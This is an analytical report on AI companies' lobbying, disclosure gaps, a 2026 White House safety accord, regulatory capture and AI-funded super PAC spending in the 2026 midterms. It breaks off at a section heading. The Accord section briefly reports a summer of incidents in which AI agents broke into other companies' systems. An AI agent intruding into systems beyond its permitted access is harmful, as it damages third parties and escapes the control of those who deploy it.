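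These six are a small fraction of the organisations that lobby on AI. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, drawing on an OpenSecrets analysis, counts 774 that did so in 2025, including hospitals, banks and weapons makers. More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI that year, according to a Public Citizen report that Moore (2026) describes in *AI Boom on K Street*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work. Many of their clients want to use AI or sell it to the government, and have no particular view on whether advanced models need licences.

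### Why the totals disagree

In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), POGO reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter. The companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million.

Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, which do differ among the companies. *Tax Corner* (2005), a law firm's newsletter, explains that a business may report the lobbying costs it calculates for its tax return instead of applying the definitions in the lobbying law. Nvidia does this, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's definitions. The tax rules include lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public, but cover fewer executive branch officials. Nvidia's $2.15 million and Anthropic's $2.11 million therefore measure somewhat different things, and the small difference between them means little. But different methods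 can't explain why the stated total exceeds the sum of the three companies' figures.

Double counting is a likelier explanation. If a company spends $700,000 on its own lobbyists and $300,000 on an outside firm, it reports $1 million, and the firm separately reports $300,000 in income. Anyone who adds the two reports gets $1.3 million. Dan Auble, a researcher at OpenSecrets, warned about this mistake in a reply to Bach's *Income vs Expenses* (2025), a discussion thread for people who work with the data. POGO has not confirmed that it added the reports this way, but Infobae's running total for Nvidia also suggests double counting. That total is $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, while the three quarterly figures in the table add up to $4.7 million.

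POGO's finding that spending is rising holds even if this is an error, because the companies' own figures show a steeper rise from the second quarter to the third (31%) than POGO's do (22%).

Totals for Google depend on whether the rest of Alphabet is included. Axios put Google's second-quarter spending at $3.57 million in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), while Issue One put Alphabet's at $5.3 million. Fortune (2026) notes that Alphabet files lobbying reports through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube.

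Nobody can tell how much of the lobbying money went on AI, because companies list many subjects on one report and give one total. Veeraraghavan and Dinesh searched the titles of the bills that each company lobbied on in 2024 for AI-related words. They found such words in 11 of Meta's 43 bills, 30 of Microsoft's 126, and all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, although Anthropic had only four. If Meta's spending in the third quarter of 2026 followed the same proportion, about $1.5 million of it would have gone on AI, which is less than Anthropic spent. There is no reason to think that spending is proportional to the number of bills, but Meta's position at the top of the table still doesn't show that it lobbies hardest on AI.

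### What the disclosures leave out

Federal law defines a lobbyist narrowly. The person must make more than one contact with a covered official and spend at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying over a three-month period, according to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House. The president is a covered official, but a chief executive who has dinner with the president every month will probably stay far below 20%. The company may have to count the cost of the executive's time as a lobbying expense, but it does not have to name the executive as a lobbyist or report what the two discussed.

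The law also leaves out many conversations with career civil servants, because most of them, including senior ones who may write technical standards, are not covered officials. Discussions required by a government contract do not count as lobbying either, which matters for companies that sell AI to federal agencies and talk to their staff every week.

Nvidia's chip sales to China show how much can happen outside lobbying disclosures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House in early December 2025 and said they had discussed export controls. Within a week, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. Congress meanwhile dropped limits on such sales from the annual defence bill, as Bloomberg Government reports in *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Those limits included Jim Banks's proposal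 to give American buyers priority.

Huang's meeting with Trump is better evidence of influence than a spending total, because we know what Huang wanted and what Trump then decided. But Trump might have approved the chip sales without the meeting. Some of his own advisers had argued that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology, and the government was to receive a quarter of the revenue.

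Some executives also have formal positions. According to Issue One, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen all joined a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One also says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Issue One campaigns for tighter rules on these companies, so it is not a neutral source. If its account of the hearing is right, the executives' access changed a decision in a way that lobbying totals would not show.

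Companies also hire people whom officials already know. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, worked in the Clinton White House, and Tarun Chhabra went from President Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic. Such people bring expertise, which fits Hall and Deardorff's theory, but their connections seem to be worth money on their own. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. They still knew as much about policy, so clients had apparently been paying for the connection.

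Trade associations let companies lobby without putting their own names to it. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier. An association must name any member that helps plan its lobbying and contributes more than $5,000 towards it in a quarter, but it doesn't have to name a company that only pays dues. Some industry groups say they don't lobby at all. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched the Frontier Model Forum specifically to engage with governments on AI policy, and that the forum did not plan to lobby.

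States keep separate lobbying records. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, as legislators there considered safeguards on AI. Companies' contributions to super PACs appear in election filings instead.

Private access matters more when the government makes policy one company at a time. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped the release of Anthropic's Fable model by imposing export controls over cybersecurity concerns, and the company scrambled to negotiate. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, compared such policies to letters addressed to a single company, in contrast to rules that apply to everyone. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported his remark in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), its account of a Financial Times article. Outsiders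 can usually compare a general rule's draft, public comments and final text, but they may see only the result of a decision about one company.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and announced a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. The guests Hindustan Times names in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* all came from the technology industry. Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir attended but did not sign.

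The signatories agreed to four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. This includes checking whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, or break into other systems on their own. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which the government might later write into law.

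The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies is not legally enforceable. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission could take action against a company that misled its customers about its safeguards, but it could have done so before the accord.

Companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration. The average score was about half the maximum, and on protecting the files that contain a trained model it was 17%. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so some may have done more than their scores suggest, particularly on security, where secrecy can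 be sensible.

Whether the accord was a victory for the companies depends on what would have happened without it. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had argued two months earlier that the government preferred soft signals to enforceable rules because of lobbying. But Trump had long opposed most regulation of AI, so the companies may have been dealing with a president who already shared their view. They may also have accepted more than they wanted, since the accord followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The best evidence would be the negotiations, but only the accord's text is public.

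### Regulatory capture

Kak is claiming regulatory capture. The most direct study of capture in American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts what a captured policy would look like, which companies were trying to shape policy, and how. They distinguished capture, which works against the public interest, from ordinary influence such as giving a regulator useful facts.

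Fifteen of the 17 experts described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten mentioned academic capture, for example when a company funds researchers who might otherwise criticise it. Nine pointed to companies' control over information. Seven thought officials might defer to companies because of their prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

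These numbers show only how many experts mentioned each channel, not how strong it is. The 17 interviewees were chosen for their expertise, so they may share the same assumptions and have read the same articles. The interviews were also explicitly about capture, which probably led the experts to look for it. The study predates Trump's return to office, when several technology investors and executives took government jobs. It is most useful as a list of channels to investigate. Agenda-setting came up more often than lobbying, so a study that relied only on disclosure reports might miss the channel experts mentioned most.

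### Companies that warn about their own products

Some critics describe a different form of capture, in which some AI companies want more regulation because it would hurt their competitors. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team, said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free, openly released models. David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic in 2025. Other critics regard the warnings as advertising, because they make the companies' products sound extremely capable. The companies say that their warnings are sincere.

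The argument that OpenAI lobbies out of self-interest starts with the policies it has requested. In 2023 Altman proposed that the government license the most powerful models, and a company with a large legal department can get a licence more easily than a start-up can. OpenAI is now lobbying for antitrust protection when competitors share information, and under the White House Accord a few large companies are meeting to develop standards that could become law. Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing on terms that suit them. OpenAI's antitrust request also has an innocent reason, since companies that discover a dangerous flaw or an attack should be able to warn each other without fear of a lawsuit.

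The laws that safety-minded companies have supported mostly spare small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold few start-ups reach. The accusation that these companies support regulation to hold back competitors is more plausible when the competitors are also large. If Anthropic already publishes safety reports and tests its models, a law requiring both would create little extra work for it and might create more for a less careful competitor.

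Critics who see AI companies' warnings as advertising can point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in full in 2019 because of the risk of misuse. The decision brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity, and the company released the full model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics can also point to OpenAI's opposition to a 2024 California safety bill that applied only to very expensive models, a year after Altman had asked for licensing. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, which is a coherent position, but a company that wanted publicity from its warnings without being regulated would also have opposed the bill.

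There is also good evidence that the companies' warnings are sincere. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Researchers with no company to promote give the same warnings. Taking the danger seriously has also hurt the companies' business. The export controls of June 2026 took Anthropic's models offline, and the government delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model. If the companies chose their warnings only to attract customers, they misjudged how officials would react.

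Motives seem to be mixed, and to vary between companies and between people in the same company. Many of those who warn about advanced AI probably believe what they say, but a sincere person can still favour the version of a law that suits their employer. It therefore helps to judge the warning separately from the policy that comes with it. The companies' motives have no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, which is a technical question. Their advice needs more checking when the question is whether a particular licence or exemption serves the public, because that depends on who would bear its costs. If lobbying reports recorded which side a company took on each bill, outsiders could compare its public warnings with its private requests.

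### How much lobbying changes

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, is the largest study of the question. They asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on, then followed those issues, the 98 mentioned earlier, from 1999 to 2002. This avoided the usual bias towards well-known issues. After four years, policy hadn't changed on roughly 60% of the issues, but when it did change, it tended to change a lot. The side with more money won only about half the time. Having senior government officials as allies predicted success much better than money did.

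Defenders of existing policy have the advantage because a proposal must get past committees, both chambers and the president, and its opponents need to stop it only once. Most proposals never get enough attention to reach a vote. But existing policy already reflects the power of whoever won in the past. Money might therefore matter a great deal to existing laws, even if it does little to predict which will change next year.

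In AI policy, the advantage of existing policy helps companies that oppose new federal rules but hurts those that want Congress to override state laws. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count that POGO cites, and companies that oppose new rules need only wait for most of them to die. Companies that wanted Congress to override state laws needed a change in policy, and they lost 99–1 in 2025. Kak assessed mid-2026 in much the same way, saying that the industry had publicly lost that fight but very little else about regulation had changed. The advantage of existing policy could explain both results even if lobbyists were neither unusually strong nor unusually weak. It probably matters less at the White House, where a president can allow chip sales or announce an accord without waiting for Congress.

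Companies may keep spending on lobbying, even though money predicts so little, because the returns are high. For *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang collected data on the federal energy bills of 2007 and 2008 and the energy industry's lobbying on them. Using a model of how companies compete, Kang estimated that the spending had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but an average return of over 130%.

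The two findings are compatible because a law can be worth far more to a company than the company spends on lobbying. Suppose a bill would be worth $1 billion to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing from 5% to 5.23%. Hardly anyone studying that bill could detect the difference. But 0.23% of $1 billion is $2.3 million, so the company's expected return is 130%.

Kang's estimate depends on the model and comes from a different industry, so the exact figure may not carry over to AI. But the sums at stake in AI are larger. Nvidia was worth about $6 trillion in October 2026. If an export rule would change that value by 1%, or $60 billion, shifting the odds of the rule by one in ten thousand would be worth $6 million, nearly three times what Nvidia reported spending on lobbying that quarter.

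## Election spending by AI groups

The 2026 midterms were the first elections in which people in the AI industry spent money on a large scale, and they funded opposing sides. Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president funded a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Anthropic and some of its staff provided much of the funding for a rival network, Public First. Both networks say they want federal rules for AI. Leading the Future wants light rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stricter ones and has backed the legislators who wrote several state laws.

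### From donor to advertisement

Leading the Future's parent super PAC collects the money and leaves the campaigning to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. It had sent each of them $10 million by February 2026, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) from Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI. It sent each another $10 million in the second quarter, Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

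A committee that works in only one party can use messages that would put off the other party's voters. In Texas, American Mission praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". In New York, Think Big attacked a Democrat for having worked at Palantir, which has contracts with the immigration enforcement agency. Having a committee in each party also gives the donors allies in office whichever party wins.

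The network deliberately left AI out of both messages. The Los Angeles Times reported that the network was copying Fairshake, a crypto super PAC whose 2024 advertisements focused on issues voters already cared about. AI was a poor subject for persuasion because most of the public disliked it, and in June 2026 David Shor's firm ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. A candidate who wins on immigration knows who paid for the advertisements, even though the win gives the candidate no mandate from voters on AI.

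Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit at the top of Public First, does not name its donors. It funds a Democratic super PAC (Jobs and Democracy), a Republican one (Defending Our Values) and a bipartisan one that passes on most of its money. According to Transformer's tracker, Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from the nonprofit. Anyone checking who paid for that super PAC's advertisements would therefore mostly have found Public First Action's name, not those of the original donors.

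Anthropic disclosed its gifts to the nonprofit, which Gage puts at $40 million by November, and stipulated that the money could not go towards federal elections. This restriction has less effect than it might seem, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's educational work, other donors' money is free for campaigns. In the spring, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from donors whose names voters could not see. Transformer found this odd for a group that campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

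Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but its nonprofit, Build American AI, does not. According to NOTUS, a political news site, such a group can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI without reporting them as election spending if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, has filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects campaign finance reports. It alleges that the network's super PACs Think Big and American Mission sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies, which hid the final recipients (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

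### Who paid, and what they wanted

The network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to block what its founders saw as cumbersome regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Four people supplied about 99% of its disclosed money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. Investor Ron Conway added $500,000, and a company belonging to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale added $250,000.

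OpenAI says Brockman gave in a personal capacity and that the company neither funds nor directs the network, but it is hard to judge how separate the two are. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting the network up. In May 2026 the director of Build American AI told a reporter by text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny this. The director may have meant Brockman, whose gift is in the filings.

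Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. Its disclosed individual donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and several Anthropic researchers. Carson says that Leading the Future forced his side to organise, but Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks the industry was itself reacting to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

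The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, want to make the industry's support a liability for any candidate who has it. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. By July, Guardrails Alliance had received more than $215,000 from seven OpenAI employees, in addition to its union money, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). That sum is under 1% of what the Brockmans gave to the other side.

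Meta has focused mostly on state politics. It announced $65 million for two super PACs that work on state races, and totals based on federal filings leave out this money.

### Pledges, receipts and spending

Published figures for the same network can differ by $100 million, mainly because they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
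| Money the network announced | $140m committed | $80m raised by June |
| Donations in federal filings | about $76m | no full figure, since the nonprofit does not name its donors |
| Total midterm spending | at least $54m | more than $63m, by its own count |
| Reported spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3m | $23.3m |

The bottom row shows independent expenditures, which are payments, not coordinated with any campaign, for advertisements and similar work that openly support or oppose a candidate. The figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and its page on Public First, both part of the writer Molly White's tracker. This row is the best measure of what voters saw, though it leaves out state races and advertisements that avoid the forbidden phrases.

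Announced sums are the least reliable figures. In January Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the parent super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million. The larger figure included nonprofits, which do not report to the FEC, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference the groups had actually received. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) likewise reports a figure from the group's organisers.

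Transfers, like outside firms' fees in lobbying totals, cause double counting. The parent and Think Big both report receiving the same money, and White's tracker seems to have counted some of it twice. The tracker credits the network with $80.8 million, up from its July total of $75.8 million. The difference matches a $5 million transfer that Think Big had listed among its receipts.

With this correction, Leading the Future's figures are consistent. It received about $76 million and had just over $20 million left after the election, so it must have spent about $55 million. It spent about $37 million of this on federal candidates and the rest on items such as its nonprofit, running costs and state races, including more than $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for Public First's network, because about $40 million of the spending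 it claims does not appear as independent expenditures.

Trackers' totals also differ because they have different cutoff dates and cover different groups. Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by AI super PACs as of November 6. *Election 2026* (2026), from the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, reported in June that the 17 committees it follows had raised over $237 million.

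### The New York 12th district primary

The two networks fought each other most directly in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler's retirement opened a safe Democratic seat. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future made him one of its first targets, and Think Big's mailings accused him of hypocrisy on immigration because he had worked at Palantir. Bores replied that he had left Palantir over its immigration work, and that one of its founders was helping to pay for the attacks.

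Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores, nearly all of what Leading the Future's network reported spending against candidates in the 2026 elections. Most press reports put Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million for all the pro-safety groups together, including Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found $21.3 million in spending by the two main networks in federal records, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million. Whether it spent $13 million or $15 million, Public First put more than half of its reported candidate spending into this primary.

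On June 23 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39% to 35%. Lasher told both AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them. He also promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

Lasher won by four points, so the $8 million of attacks on Bores might have decided the race. But observers had expected Lasher to win, and he had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores's allies also outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. Public First's support may have hurt Bores by letting Lasher run as the candidate no AI company had chosen.

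Although Bores lost, the district elected another supporter of AI regulation. But Congress missed out on a member who had already written an AI safety law, and that experience can matter when staff draft a bill.

### The withdrawn $25 million

The Brockmans had committed $50 million to Leading the Future, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. In September the New York Times reported that they would not pay the second half. Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

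OpenAI's staff had been complaining for months about the company's links to Leading the Future. In May employees questioned Lehane about them at a tense meeting, and on June 1 OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the group. The complaints grew after the Bores race. In internal messages obtained by Semafor, researchers and engineers warned that the donations were damaging the company's reputation and could drive staff to Anthropic, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026).

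This is fairly good evidence that the staff influenced Brockman. They told management what they objected to and how it would hurt the company, management responded, and Brockman's explanation matched their complaint. They also had unusual bargaining power, because skilled AI researchers can easily find work at a rival. But Brockman had other reasons to stop. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its executives were calling for federal safety rules while he funded a group that opposed curbs on AI, an embarrassing contradiction that Reuters reported in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

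The withdrawal probably had little effect on the elections, since Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. It may matter more for 2028. Conway, the only named donor to the network's Democratic arm, said in October that he would not give again, and Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

The Democrats won control of Congress on November 3 and flipped more than 40 House seats (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still uncalled, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. All the candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election lost.

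The winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote major AI laws in their states and had Public First's support. In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. One of its committees, Building the Future, did not appear until October and spent $2.5 million, all of it on Graham. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline", still won the heavily Republican state.

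In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The same day, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In Shor's autumn polling, AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. The two polls may differ because voters can call any number of issues a major factor, while a ranking makes them compare issues. The exit poll is good evidence that voters disliked AI, but weaker evidence that it decided their votes.

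### Did the money choose the winners?

The record of 41 wins from 48 is less impressive than it sounds because most of those candidates were in safe seats. If, for illustration, 44 of them each had a 95% chance of winning and the other four had an even chance, someone who picked the same 48 and spent nothing would expect about 44 wins. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, argues that super PACs give small sums to near-certain winners partly to improve their own win rates.

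Gage looks only at competitive general-election races and finds that Leading the Future lost all three it entered: Graham's, Aaron Flint's in Montana and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina. Looking only at competitive races is more informative, but three is a very small sample, and the selection is debatable. The only Leading the Future spending on Buckhout that White lists was in her primary. Gage also mentions a win outside the safe seats, by the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz, but doesn't count that race as competitive.

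The populist groups' perfect record needs the same scrutiny. Gage counts 11 targets and 11 defeats, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so ten people lost, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. But the same national swing hit every Republican, so the races weren't independent and a clean sweep was much more likely. The tenth target, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to show that the advertisements caused it.

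Public First's network backed candidates from both parties, which makes the influence of the Democratic wave easier to see. The Democrats it backed mostly won in November, and the Republicans mostly lost. If its money had been the main factor, the two groups should have done about equally well.

Advertisements probably matter more in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In a North Carolina primary, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat a progressive challenger. Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1.6 million supporting her, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Even a weak effect could have decided a race that close, but it is impossible to know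 whether she would have won without the money.

### Fairshake and the fear of being next

A super PAC can affect policy without changing who wins elections if members of Congress avoid an issue for fear of becoming its next target. People in Washington take this possibility seriously mainly because of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million, including $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto. It backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. Early in 2026 Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that members of both parties were scared that AI companies would copy Fairshake.

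Fairshake spent more in 2026, $166 million, but did worse in its biggest race. Brown ran for the Senate again and won, although crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him. Fairshake's Republican arm spent more than $11.9 million supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

The two Ohio elections are a useful comparison because Brown ran in both and faced similar opposition spending. He lost in 2024, when Republicans were doing well nationally, and won in 2026, when Democrats were, even though crypto groups spent more the second time. Fairshake may therefore have got too much credit for his 2024 defeat, but his 2026 win doesn't show that its money had no effect.

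Politicians' fear of the money depends on how powerful they believe it is, so the 2026 results could weaken that fear even if the money was never very powerful. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, thinks members of Congress will now be much more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending. But the Bores race could still worry a member in a safe seat, who has more to fear from a primary than from the other party. Kovacevich says both networks use their spending to send signals to other politicians. Leading the Future signals that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry may face an $8 million campaign, while Public First signals that such a person will have help.

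To test whether fear keeps members from introducing AI bills, researchers could check whether, after a case like Bores's, members who face competitive primaries sponsor fewer such bills than similar members who don't face them. For now the only evidence is politicians' statements, which suggest that campaign support does little to make politicians loyal. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on his campaign for governor. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails.

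Fear of election spending would help most with blocking laws. Senate rules require 60 votes to advance most bills, so opponents of regulation can block one by deterring 41 senators from supporting it. But Leading the Future also wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and that would need 60 votes too.

### Access for donors

Donations may also get people meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested this in an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. In 2013 the group emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. In a third of the offices, chosen at random, the email called these members "local campaign donors". In the rest, it called them "local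 constituents". The emails were otherwise the same.

About half the offices in each group agreed to a meeting, so calling people donors did not get them in more often, but it did get them meetings with more senior people. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations (eight offices) and 2.4% of the others (three offices). For any senior official, including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though they rest on few meetings.

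Because the choice of offices was random, politicians' existing agreement with donors can't explain the difference. However, the study provides almost no evidence about influence. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the bill never came to a vote.

The finding may not apply to every kind of official. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how American city governments handled requests for public records and found no evidence that donors had an advantage. Cities are legally required to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can decline any meeting, so the two results don't conflict.

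Kalla and Broockman suggest, in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, that if ordinary donors get such an advantage, large donors must have far easier access still. That is plausible, but the biggest AI donors run important companies and would get most meetings without donating. Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, in the second half of 2025 (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*), and a year later he signed the Accord at the White House. Dario Amodei, whose company was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had funded the campaign for stricter rules, signed it too. For executives like these, a donation may affect how warmly officials receive them more than whether they get a meeting. Donations probably do more to improve access for people officials have never heard of, like the CREDO members in the experiment.

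## News coverage, paid campaigns and online media

Lobbyists and donors reach officials directly, but most voters and many members of Congress learn about AI from the news and online media. Editors and reporters therefore set much of the agenda on AI, so AI companies and their critics now both pay for journalism, advertising and videos.

### How a claim becomes news

A lot of AI news begins with a company announcement. The company releases a model, publishes its own test results and offers an executive for interviews, and reporters have to work quickly because their rivals have the same material. Finding out how a new system affects people takes longer, and by then attention has often moved on. Experts interviewed for Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* said newsrooms can't keep up with the releases, and one had noticed that reporters tend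 to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

Companies have less control over leaks. When Semafor obtained messages in which OpenAI staff complained about Greg Brockman's political donations, OpenAI did not choose the subject or the date. Resignations can become news in the same way. Leakers also have motives, and they choose which messages to pass on.

A Canadian study found that technology reporters repeatedly interviewed the same few AI enthusiasts, especially computer scientists, according to The Conversation's *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*. One reporter explained that the people who make AI seemed the best people to ask about it.

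The political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed in 1990 that reporters "index" their stories to the debate among officials, so that a story includes about the same range of views as officials express. His main case was The New York Times' coverage of American aid to rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s, where criticism of the policy became rarer once Congress stopped opposing it. The habit is practical for reporters because officials can act on their opinions, which makes those opinions news, and because a reporter who quotes both sides of a Senate dispute is hard to accuse of bias.

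If Bennett is right, a company's warnings should get more coverage once the government takes an interest in the company, even if the warnings stay the same. Something like this happened to Anthropic. In 2025 it had 4% of the coverage of AI companies, against OpenAI's 22%, according to *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* by CARMA, which analyses media coverage for businesses. Marketing-Interactive reports that Anthropic's share rose to 17% in the first half of 2026. CARMA attributes the rise to Anthropic's disputes with the government over military AI and export controls, but Anthropic was also growing quickly, which would have brought it more coverage anyway. The theory fits the events of September 2026 less well. As Mowshowitz describes, Jacob Coxon's resignation was in the news before lawmakers hurried to respond.

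### Who gets quoted

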